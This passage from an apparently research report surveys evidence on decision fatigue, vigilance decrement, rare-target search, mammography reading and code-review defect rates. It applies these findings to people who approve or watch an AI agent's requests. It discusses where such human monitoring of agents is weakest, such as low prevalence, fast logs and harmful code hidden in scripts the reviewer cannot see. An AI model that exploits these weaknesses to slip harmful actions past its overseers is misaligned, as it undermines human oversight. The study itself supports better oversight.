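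The order of the patients was probably close to random. *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries* explains that neither a patient's problem nor any personal characteristic should have influenced the order, and that surgeons in Sweden's public system don't earn more by operating. Scheduling an operation does create more work for the surgeon, who has to file a separate record and sometimes arrange tests.

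The study covered only eight surgeons, though, so its margin of error is itself uncertain. A shift averaged just over six appointments, so a long run of decisions wasn't what tired the surgeons. The researchers also didn't measure whether the patients needed surgery. Patients seen late in a shift may have missed operations that would have helped them, or those seen early may have had operations they didn't need.

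*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, the Scottish medical helpline. The researchers measured how often nurses referred callers to another health professional for the same day, which is the safest choice for the caller but the most expensive for the health service. The odds of such a referral rose by 5.5% with every call since the nurse's last break. On average, they were 49% higher just before a break than just after the previous one. If nurses referred half of their callers just after a break, they would refer about 60% just before the next.

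The number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no significant difference. If fatigue caused the pattern, it built up over seven or eight calls and disappeared after a short rest. The study measured how the nurses' choices changed, not how good they were. Some of the extra referrals may have been unnecessary, but others may have caught illnesses that a fresher nurse would have missed.

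Antibiotic prescribing is a better case for judging quality, because doctors are known to prescribe too many antibiotics. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell et al., 2024) analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian family doctors. The odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7% over 15 further patients, about an average working day. The doctors prescribed antibiotics in 12.1% of consultations overall, and that increase in the odds would raise the rate to about 13%, or one extra prescription per hundred patients.

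The raw increase looks larger, from 10% for the first patient of the day to 16.6% for the fortieth. But only very busy doctors see a fortieth patient, and they may prescribe more antibiotics all day. The main analysis adjusted for the patient's age, sex and several other characteristics, but not for the complaint that brought the patient in. If people with sore throats tend to come in the afternoon, prescriptions will rise even if the doctors never tire. Doctors overprescribe antibiotics in general, but Maier and colleagues did not check whether the extra prescriptions late in the day were unnecessary.

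Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, could compare patients with the same diagnosis. In 95,809 visits to Israeli military clinics for infections of the nose, throat or airways, doctors prescribed antibiotics 9.7% of the time at eight in the morning, 9.6% at noon, 8.3% at one and 8.8% at four. That is no rise at all. (An earlier study by Linder and colleagues did find more antibiotic prescriptions later in the day.)

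### A bank's approval queue

Baer and Schnall studied the work most like an approval queue, that of credit officers at a large bank. Customers who couldn't keep up with their loan payments asked for easier terms. An algorithm handled the 64,950 straightforward requests in the month studied, and officers approved or rejected the harder ones. The researchers analysed 26,501 decisions by 30 full-time officers, who each decided 46 requests a day on average and up to 134 on the busiest days.

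The officers approved 39.95% of requests. Before 11am, a typical request had a 36.3% chance of approval. Compared with that, the chance was 4.2 percentage points lower between 1pm and 2pm, about the same between 3pm and 5pm, and 3.8 points lower after 5pm. The officers usually had lunch between 1pm and 3pm, so rest could explain the afternoon recovery. But the bank did not log breaks, so the researchers couldn't compare decisions before and after an actual break.

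The order of cases is less of a problem here than for the parole boards. The bank's software assigned requests to officers, who could not choose among them. Repayment rates also hardly varied with the hour of the decision, which suggests that the midday requests were not unusually risky. Approvals did take slightly longer than rejections, coming an average of 12.9 minutes after the previous decision compared with 11.2. This could make approvals rarer before lunch if officers put off long cases, but adjusting for the time spent made little difference to the midday dip.

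Baer and Schnall also knew which customers later paid what they owed. They estimated that the officers would have approved 569 more requests that month if they had kept to their early-morning standards, and that 32 more customers would then have repaid, bringing in an extra $509,023.

This measures quality, which the studies of surgeons and nurses don't, but the loss is modelled rather than observed. Customers repaid in 52.6% of approved cases and 38.7% of rejected ones. Some of that gap exists because officers approved the more promising customers. The researchers adjusted for the facts in the bank's records, but an officer may have seen something in an application that the records don't include. The $509,023 also excludes what the bank gives up when it eases a loan's terms.

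More importantly, the model treats approval as beneficial for every loan, so the best officer would have approved everything. The estimate therefore measures the cost of strictness, not how well officers told good requests from bad ones. Testing whether that ability declined would require checking whether the repayment gap between approved and rejected customers narrowed around midday, but Baer and Schnall give that gap only for the day as a whole.

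Financial analysts' forecasts can be checked directly against the earnings that companies later publish. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) describes a study of 605,835 forecasts. As analysts issued more forecasts in a day, they became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. But they also tended to cover important companies first, so their later forecasts may have been worse partly because they had put less work into companies that mattered less to them.

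### Tired and fresh nurses in the same hours

The most careful of these field tests comes from the same university as the surgeon study and shares two of its four authors, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, with that study. In it, Andersson and colleagues complained that researchers in this area could usually choose among many measures of tiredness and many outcomes after seeing the data. To prevent this, they fixed their hypotheses, data selection rules and analysis in advance, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the main data.

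One study examined nurses at 1177, Sweden's medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). A nurse handles about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, and the system assigns callers to nurses more or less at random.

Both hypotheses follow from rational inattention. If tiredness makes information harder to gather, a tired nurse should more often give her personal default, the rating she gives most often for that type of complaint. She should also give higher ratings on average, because sending a caller to a doctor is a safe choice when she hasn't asked enough questions to rule out something serious.

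The main comparison uses the hours when shifts overlap. Between 1pm and 5pm on weekdays, nurses near the end of a morning shift take calls alongside nurses who have just arrived. The comparison covers 9,648 calls taken by 143 nurses. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours and had handled about 26 calls on average. The afternoon nurses had been there for little more than half an hour and had handled about four. Both groups drew callers from the same pool at the same time, so a difference in the nurses' ratings would be hard to attribute to differences between the callers.

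The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. They used only breaks with at least five calls on each side, spaced no more than five minutes apart. The table shows the results of all four tests. A positive d or an odds ratio above 1 would fit decision fatigue.

| Comparison | Outcome | Effect of being more tired | 95% interval | Times likelier if there is no effect |
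|---|---|---|---|---|
| End or start of shift | Personal default | odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| End or start of shift | Urgency rating | d = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.102 | 22 |
| Before or after a break | Personal default | odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before or after a break | Urgency rating | d = −0.04 | −0.103 to 0.020 | 48 |

Here d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not the d′ that measures sensitivity. An effect of 0.05 is 0.07 of a step on the five-step scale, equivalent to tired nurses rating one call in 14 a step higher than fresh nurses would. Before breaks, when the nurses should have been more tired, both differences were in the direction opposite to what the theory predicts.

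The last column makes the case against fatigue look stronger than it is. It comes from Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses and depend on how large an effect one expected. Andersson and colleagues allowed for a huge range of effects, with a standard deviation of 10 points on a five-step scale. This counts against the fatigue hypothesis, because most of those effects are impossibly large. With an expected effect of around 0.2 standard deviations or less, the urgency ratings in the shift comparison would give a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way.

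The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.2, half the size they had found in surgeons. The interval for urgency ends at about 0.1, so an effect as large as the one in surgeons is very unlikely in these nurses after a full shift, though a tiny one remains possible.

When shifts overlapped, tired nurses rated callers almost exactly as fresh ones did. Without that comparison, the data would have looked like good evidence for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8am, 19.3% at around 6pm and 21.1% at around midnight. During afternoon and night shifts, they also seemed to give it more often the more calls they had taken. These patterns probably arose because different people call at different times. For example, people who call in the evening, after family doctors' clinics close, may have more pressing problems.

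The Swedish comparison of calls before and after breaks is the most relevant evidence on the Scottish result because the work is very similar. The two results disagree, but the Swedish comparison has weaknesses. The researchers had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork. And with 21 calls and two or three breaks in a shift, the last five calls before a break may come only a few calls later in a run than the first five after it.

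Neither study recorded whether the nurses' decisions were right. If tired nurses in Sweden had overrated some callers and underrated others by as much, the average rating would have stayed the same. The test of personal defaults might have detected some of those errors, but not reliably. The nurses also used software that guided them through the caller's symptoms, which may have protected them from lapses, whereas a reviewer who sees only a command and two buttons has no such guidance.

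### Which option is the easy one?

Results in the rest of the medical literature are about evenly divided. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. The effect was significant in 45% of the quantitative tests for decision fatigue. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold, so something else is behind these results, though not necessarily fatigue. Changes in who arrives at what hour could produce many of them, as the Swedish ratings show. Researchers who can choose the outcome after seeing the data also have several chances to find a pattern.

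Researchers can often also choose which direction of change to attribute to fatigue. Most versions of the theory predict that tired people drift towards the easier option, but researchers seldom have an independent way to tell which option is easier. The table lists some of the shifts they have attributed to fatigue.

| Decision-maker | Shift later in the session or day | Why this is supposed to be easier |
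|---|---|---|
| Parole judges | More refusals | Leaves things as they are and takes less writing |
| Surgeons | Fewer operations | Avoids a big decision |
| Helpline nurses | More same-day referrals | Is the safest choice for the caller |
| Family doctors | More antibiotics | Pleases the patient and saves explaining alternatives |
| Family doctors | Fewer statins, which lower cholesterol | Saves checking test results and persuading the patient |
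| Military doctors | Less sick leave | Suits the army |
| Credit officers | More rejections | Is the usual outcome |

Each explanation is plausible by itself, but together they could account for almost any result. In the military study, doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Gutman and colleagues suggest that refusing saves a tired doctor effort and fits the organisation's needs. Yet they describe antibiotics as the easy option because a prescription satisfies the patient and keeps the visit short. A sick note does the same for a soldier who wants one, so the antibiotic argument would also have explained a rise in sick leave during the day.

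The bank study has a similar weakness. Baer and Schnall called rejection the default because officers rejected about 60% of requests. But the bank's system could not distinguish a plain rejection from one with a counterproposal, and drafting new terms for a struggling customer may be harder than approving the request.

The Australian study of family doctors did better, because it made different predictions for different drugs. Maier and colleagues expected prescriptions to rise for antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives), which doctors often overprescribe, and to fall for statins and osteoporosis drugs, which doctors often underprescribe. Antibiotic prescriptions rose as predicted, and the odds of a prescription fell by 21.9% for statins and 25.0% for osteoporosis drugs over 15 more patients. Opioids showed no clear change. Benzodiazepines fell by 6.3%, against the prediction,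 but this fall did not appear in an earlier set of data.

A much simpler rule, that tired doctors drift towards whatever they do most often, also gets three of the five predictions right. Doctors prescribed each drug on the list in at most about one consultation in eight, so under this rule all five should become rarer, and three did.

Under the theory of rational inattention, a person's default is the choice she would make if she could not look at the case at all, so it can be identified in advance. For someone who supervises an AI agent, the default is usually approval because nearly all requests are harmless, but this depends on the stakes. If one request in 60 is harmful, approving unread is the better choice only if a missed harm is less than 59 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Above that ratio, the theory predicts that a tired reviewer will refuse more. An experimenter could establish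 the predicted direction beforehand by asking reviewers what they would do with a request they could not open.

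## Do people miss more rare problems the longer they look for them?

The professionals in these studies had a real choice to make in most cases, but a person who approves an agent's requests usually has nothing to refuse. Her main task is to notice the rare harmful request. Psychologists call this kind of work vigilance and have studied it since the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, these trained and motivated observers missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published the results of his clock test in 1948.

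In the apparatus Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a 6-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, covering the same distance every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. One movement in a hundred was a skip, which made skips somewhat rarer than the harmful request in a queue of 60.

People detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In one experiment, participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found a similar pattern. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

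Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent this decline. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. In another version, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but when the call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, they improved sharply. A third group had a second display that supposedly showed an aircraft entering a danger zone. Mackworth told them to expect more signals at that point, but the warning made no difference.

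### Which tasks show a loss of sensitivity?

Fewer detections could mean a loss of sensitivity, a change of criterion, or both. The first studies to separate the two appeared in 1963 and had conflicting results. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Broadbent and Gregory found only a change of criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity.

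In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when items came at most 2.5 seconds apart and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. It did not fall when each item contained all the information they needed, as when they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise.

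See and colleagues (1995) found losses across a much wider range of tasks. Their meta-analysis combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity was lower at the end of the watch than at the start in the great majority of conditions. The table shows the average loss for 136 of them, with the number of conditions in brackets.

| What the watcher compares | Type of signal | Slow pace | Fast pace |
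|---|---|---|---|
| Things in view together | Physical, such as brightness | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Things in view together | Symbols, such as digits | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| An item with a remembered standard | Physical | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| An item with a remembered standard | Symbols | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The average effect over all conditions was 0.71. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.04 to 0.10 from the large ego-depletion replications, because See and colleagues divided each loss by the error left over after comparing people with themselves. That error is usually smaller than the variation between people, which makes the effect look bigger. In an earlier review, John Swets put the fall in d′ at about 20% in the experiments that found one.

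Pace mattered most in two of the four kinds of task. When watchers compared a physical quality with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. When the task used symbols in full view, the loss rose from almost nothing to about 0.5. In the other two kinds, a faster pace went with slightly smaller losses.

Approval requests consist of symbols and arrive slowly. Even the practitioner who complained of having to click every 10 seconds was answering only six a minute. Only four conditions in the table combine symbols with a slow pace. One showed no loss and the other three averaged 0.78, so the meta-analysis is little help in predicting what happens to someone who reads commands.

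### Exhausted, bored or elsewhere

People give vigilance tasks high ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Grier (2003) contrasts this evidence with the traditional explanation for why people miss more over time, which is that watching is too easy to keep them alert. The high ratings are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

Those ratings helped make resource depletion the leading theory. According to this theory, continuous watching drains a limited capacity for processing information, which its supporters distinguish from the willpower in ego depletion. According to a rival, resource control theory, the capacity stays the same but people devote less of it to the task. They fail to keep their attention on the display, or choose not to, and start thinking about other things.

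Watchers may also detect fewer signals over time because they learn how rare the signals are, without anything failing. Craig's analysis of 30 studies, as described by Klein and Feltmate, found that people report too many signals at the start of a watch and then bring their reports closer to the true number. As a result, they detect fewer signals but also raise fewer false alarms.

If watching exhausts people, detections should fall faster on harder tasks, but if it bores them, harder tasks should reduce the decline. Experiments have found both. In experiments by Warm and colleagues, participants looked for certain pairs of digits, and detections fell over time with a simple rule (the digits differ by no more than one) but rose with a more complicated one. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise. The effect of pace in the meta-analysis fits the exhaustion explanation better.

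Workload ratings don't settle which theory is right, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull is also hard work. Mackworth's telephone call is harder to reconcile with the depletion theory. If watchers improved as soon as someone spoke to them, without any rest, they must still have had unused capacity. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one theory will explain all the results, and think several causes often operate together.

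The theories also predict different kinds of mistake. Someone who has learned that signals are rare should change her criterion but keep her sensitivity. Someone who is running out of capacity should become less sensitive. Someone whose mind wanders may judge normally most of the time but miss every signal, however obvious, when her attention lapses. Experimenters need more than a single catch rate and a single false alarm rate to tell these theories apart.

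### A weaker eye or an absent mind?

In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments was an artefact. In an easy task, people raise almost no false alarms from the start. If they then demand more evidence before reporting, detections fall but false alarms can barely fall further, so d′, the calculated measure of sensitivity, drops even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

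Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this artefact by asking participants to report words for four-legged animals. One group saw mostly words for household objects, with a few decoys, such as animals without four legs, that produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to only the targets and decoys, the criterion still shifted over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real, but object that Thomson and colleagues overlook a great deal of older research and that their argument doesn't justify rejecting sensitivity losses in general.

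A better method varies the strength of the signals. The share of items a person reports, plotted against signal strength, forms an S-shaped curve called a psychometric curve. If the person requires more evidence before reporting an item, the whole curve shifts sideways. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Guesses raise the bottom of the curve, and lapses of attention lower the top because they cause the person to miss even the strongest signals.

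We can apply the same idea to the reviewers from the start of the report, whose catch rate fell from 80% to 60%. The table also includes borderline requests, which raise half as much extra suspicion as ordinary harmful requests, and blatant ones, which raise twice as much.

| Reviewer | False alarm rate | Catches borderline | Catches ordinary | Catches blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10% | 41% | 80% | nearly 100% |
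| More lenient | 3% | 21% | 60% | 99% |
| Less sensitive | 10% | 30% | 60% | 96% |
| Approves one in four unread | 7.5% | 31% | 60% | 75% |

Late in the queue, all three reviewers miss 40% of ordinary harmful requests, but only the one who has stopped reading some requests misses a quarter of the blatant ones.

*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults. Participants demanded more evidence, were less sensitive and lapsed more often in the last part of a watch than in the first.

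Later analyses have given little support to the loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a commentary on McCarley and Yamani's paper, applied the same analysis to 553 people who had done a different task, and found the changes in criterion and lapse rate but no loss of sensitivity. It suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard for comparison, and that their memory of it may have faded. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported a preregistered replication in which the criterion and lapses again accounted for most of the decline.

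*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, reports the largest test of a task meant to wear people down. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise 40 times a minute, under conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The analysis found decisive evidence against such a loss, and traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified statistical model.

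Most vigilance tasks ask people to respond only when they see a signal, so silence can mean either a deliberate "no" or a lapse in attention. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, avoided this problem by having participants classify every image as short or long in duration. Missing answers became more common over time, but they did not explain the fall in detections. Among the answers people did give, the criterion rose steadily, meaning they became less willing to report a signal, while d′, which measures their ability to distinguish signals from non-signals, hardly changed.

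One of these experiments resembles the work of checking software. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four numbers representing activity on four servers, and they pressed a key if the numbers looked high enough to suggest an attack. A fifth of the displays represented attacks. The analysis covered 180 people, who each did the task for 12 minutes.

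Between the first and last four minutes, the catch rate fell by one percentage point, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.6. The share of moments when participants weren't paying attention rose from about 5% to 7%, but they became slightly better at estimating the averages, which partly made up for it. Twelve minutes is short, although the same laboratory has measured a decline over the same length of time with visual signals.

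### When the target hardly ever comes

Separate studies compare searches for common targets with searches for rare ones. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in simulated X-rays of baggage. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some experiments where at most one display in ten held a target.

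*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that also found the effect in professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers looking for hazards.

These searchers stop looking too soon, and not necessarily because they are tired. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes this to rarely finding anything, which leads people to settle for inspecting less of each display before they answer "nothing there". Their eyes never reach many of the targets they miss. In an approval queue, the equivalent would be reading only the first few words of a long command. People also become more reluctant to call something a target, as the identity-document checkers did when mismatches were rare.

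Mind wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 people when targets appeared on 10% and 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback on accuracy. It also produced more false alarms.

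Rarity and time on watch are different causes of missed signals, but their effects probably overlap. Laboratory participants often practise with frequent signals before the watch begins. In the network-monitoring experiment, half of the practice displays showed attacks, compared with a fifth during the watch. People who train with frequent signals continue to detect more of them after signals become rare, so detection may decline during a watch partly because people are getting used to the new rate.

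An experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), which varied the share of displays with a signal from 2% to 36%, supports this. Participants' criterion rose during the watch, and it rose more when signals were rare, while d′ did not change with time. Someone who has supervised agents for months already knows that almost every request is harmless, so she may be as lenient at the first request of the day as a laboratory participant is after half an hour.

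### A million mammograms

Breast screening offers evidence on how well people find rare problems in long runs of cases, because about one woman in a hundred has cancer and missed cancers eventually come to light. In England, two specialists examine each woman's X-rays. Both normally work through a batch of 30 to 50 women in the same order, so if both tire, they do so while examining the same women's X-rays.

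The CO-OPS trial tested whether changing that order would help. According to its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the second reader in the intervention group went through the batch in reverse, so the images that one reader saw last were the first the other saw. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, the two readers together should find more cancers this way than if both used the same order.

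The trial ran for a year from 2012 in 46 screening centres and included over a million women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2016 that reversing the order had no effect on how many cancers the readers found. But a typical batch covered only about 35 women, and in most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so a small decline in each reader's performance could have gone unnoticed.

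A later analysis of the same data, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), looked at each reader separately and over much longer runs. It followed 360 readers through up to 200 women's cases in a row, counting a new run whenever a reader had entered no decision for 20 minutes. It used only the first reader's decision on each woman and counted a cancer as missed if it appeared within three years of a clear result.

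| Position since last break | Women recalled for further tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The readers got faster and recalled fewer women, and most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms. Neither the share of cancers they caught nor their d′ fell significantly, but their criterion rose.

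Half of the batches ran backwards, and recalls and reading times fell in both directions, so the order of cases doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern also didn't arise because fast, lenient readers chose longer runs, since it appeared among runs of similar length too.

"No significant loss" does not rule out some loss. For every five additional women, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to about 8% fewer cancers found, with a range from roughly 21% fewer to 3% more. The range is this wide even with a million women because cancer is so rare. Screening found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so an 8% loss would mean less than one extra missed cancer per 1,000, alongside 14 fewer recalls. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary test.

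*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* covers about 3 million Norwegian readings. After statistical modelling, the share of cancers that radiologists caught was 88.7% at place 10 in a batch and 87.7% at place 60. The number of cancers they correctly flagged fell much more, from 7.2 per 1,000 readings in the first three places to 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th place. But missed cancers did not become more common in the later places, so there must have been fewer cancers to find there, which means the order of the cases was not random.

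### Baggage screeners and radar operators

In one covert American test, airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives. Such tests don't show whether the misses came late in a shift, and screeners may miss that many from the start.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study that compared X-ray screeners at an international airport who worked the usual 20 minutes with others who could continue for up to 60 minutes and stop when they liked. Software added images of threats to real bags, so the researchers knew what the screeners should have found. The two groups caught similar shares of these threats.

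Detection fell over time when bags came at a high rate, but there was little sign of a decline at low or medium rates. The study had only 22 screeners, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. The added threats also made targets more common than real weapons are, which may have kept the screeners more alert. Screeners who chose when to stop reported being more engaged in the work.

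Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 publications on the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs. These were the baggage study, a Norwegian screening study, and two studies of radar operators. One of the radar studies, a wartime report, found that detection of submarines fell after 30 minutes and detection of aircraft after 45. The other mixed simulated signals into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators.

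### From a radar screen to an approval queue

In laboratory experiments, a signal appears briefly at a time the experimenter chose, and someone who looks away cannot go back to it. A permission prompt stays on screen, so a reviewer who realises at request 47 that her mind has wandered can reread it before she clicks. Broadbent, reviewing the early experiments in *Decision and Stress*, concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. The mammography results are consistent with this.

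Someone who lets an agent run freely and watches its log, ready to stop it, is much more like Mackworth's participants. The agent sets the pace, and she may have only a second or two to intervene. The laboratory results are a better guide for her, and half an hour of watching may already be too long.

Self-pacing also protects people only when they have time to slow down. The baggage screeners' performance declined when the load was high. A developer with 60 requests waiting and a deadline in an hour may set her own pace, but she has about a minute for each request if she does nothing else.

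Mammogram readers also have skills that may make speed safer. To qualify, they must examine at least 5,000 women's images a year, and experts can tell within a quarter of a second that something in an image looks wrong. By the 200th woman, they were spending 25% less time on each, without a clear loss of accuracy. A reviewer approving `python3 setup.py` can't spot harm at a glance in the same way, because any harmful code is inside a script that isn't on her screen.

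Findings about rarity apply to approval queues more directly than findings about time on watch. One harmful request in 60 is a prevalence of 1.7%, close to the prevalence at which Wolfe and colleagues' searchers missed targets four times as often as when targets were common. A reviewer who expects nothing to be wrong may look at request 1 as briefly as request 60. Her catch rate would then be low throughout the queue, and shortening the queue would not raise it.

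## Why do reviewers find fewer defects per line in larger code changes?

In a code review, a developer checks a colleague's proposed change to a program for mistakes before it is added. The review tool shows her the added and deleted lines file by file, and she can comment, ask for corrections or approve the change.

Reviewing code is closer to approving an agent's requests than reading mammograms is, because the reviewer has to work out what a piece of code would do. Code changes also vary far more in size than mammograms, from three lines to three thousand. Reviewers report fewer defects per line in large changes than in small ones. This may be because people can't review large changes properly, as many teams conclude, but it can also have harmless causes, which the best-known study of the question can't rule out.

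### Two hundred lines and an hour

The usual advice on the size of a review goes back to SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. For ten months up to May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco Systems used its tool to review every change to MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, described the results in his book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. He stressed to Dr. Dobb's that this was production code, not an academic exercise. On CM Crossroads, the company reported 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, or about 1,280 lines per review.

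The tool recorded how many lines each review covered and how long it took, but SmartBear did not fully trust the defects that reviewers had logged. Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the company instead picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. It counted as a defect every change to the code that would not have happened without the review. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but found none in 61% of reviews.

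Reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change was longer than about 200 lines, and in shorter changes they often found several times the average. Reviewers who covered more than 450 lines an hour also found fewer defects per line than average 87% of the time. SmartBear advised developers to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

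The time limit has the weakest support. In the company's summary, it comes from dividing 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour, which gives one hour. The summary adds that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes. According to the book's conclusions, as Conley quotes them, detection plummets after that time, but the same chapter describes the number of defects found per hour as constant across reviews.

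SmartBear also had a commercial interest in the study. It mentions the study on a customer page, next to a Cisco team's verdict that SmartBear's tool is the best available. That doesn't make the numbers wrong. The bigger problem is that the study was observational. Developers chose how much to change and how fast to read, so large changes may have differed from small ones in ways other than size.

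### What a fall in density can mean

Suppose reviewers report two defects in every change, whatever its size. They then report 20 defects per 1,000 lines in a 100-line change and 2 per 1,000 in a 1,000-line change, which is 90% lower. Whether they miss more in the larger change depends on how many defects each change contains. The table shows the catch rate, here the share of existing defects that reviewers find, under two assumptions.

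| Lines in the change | Defects reported | Reported per 1,000 lines | Catch rate if every change contains 4 defects | Catch rate if there are 40 defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 400 | 2 | 5 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 5% |

The same reports could come from reviewers who stay equally careful as changes grow, or from reviewers who miss nearly every defect in large changes. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Some changes are long because they are repetitive. For example, a developer who renames a function may alter 80 files without making a single difficult decision. Other changes are long because they do a lot, and their parts can interact in ways that create extra mistakes.

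Chance also produces some very high densities in small changes. Two defects in a 20-line change amount to 100 per 1,000 lines, three times the Cisco average, whereas a 1,000-line change would need 100 defects to match that. If reviewers found 32 defects per 1,000 lines on average in changes of every size, and those defects were scattered at random, about one 20-line change in seven would reach a density of 100, but almost no 1,000-line change would. The highest points on a graph of density against size would therefore be among the small changes even if size made no difference. Chance can explain why some short changes had several times the average density, but not why the average falls as changes get larger.

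SmartBear attributed low defect density to poorer reviewing in large changes, but to cleaner code in changes that the author had annotated for the reviewer beforehand. These annotated changes made up about 15% of reviews and never had more than 30 defects per 1,000 lines. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made reviewers less careful. It then read 300 of these reviews, found that reviewers often argued with the notes, and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Both interpretations may be right, but defect density alone is not enough to support either.

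Reviewers may also stop reporting minor defects when a change is large. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They found that 75% had no effect on what the program visibly did, and fixing them only made the code easier to understand or modify. SmartBear's definition of a defect would include these. A reviewer faced with 1,000 lines may stop asking for clearer variable names but still look just as hard for bugs that would corrupt data. Her defect count could then fall by as much as three quarters without her missing any more of the bugs that users would notice.

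### Do fast readers miss more?

The relation between review speed and defect density is partly arithmetic, because defects per line equal defects per hour divided by lines per hour. SmartBear told readers to expect about 15 defects an hour, and 94% of its reviews stayed below 20 an hour regardless of size. At 15 an hour, a reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and one who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. The average density of 32 defects per 1,000 lines corresponds to 469 lines an hour, which is very close to the 450 above which most reviewers fell below average density. The 450-line threshold therefore adds little to the finding that reviewers found defects at a steady hourly rate.

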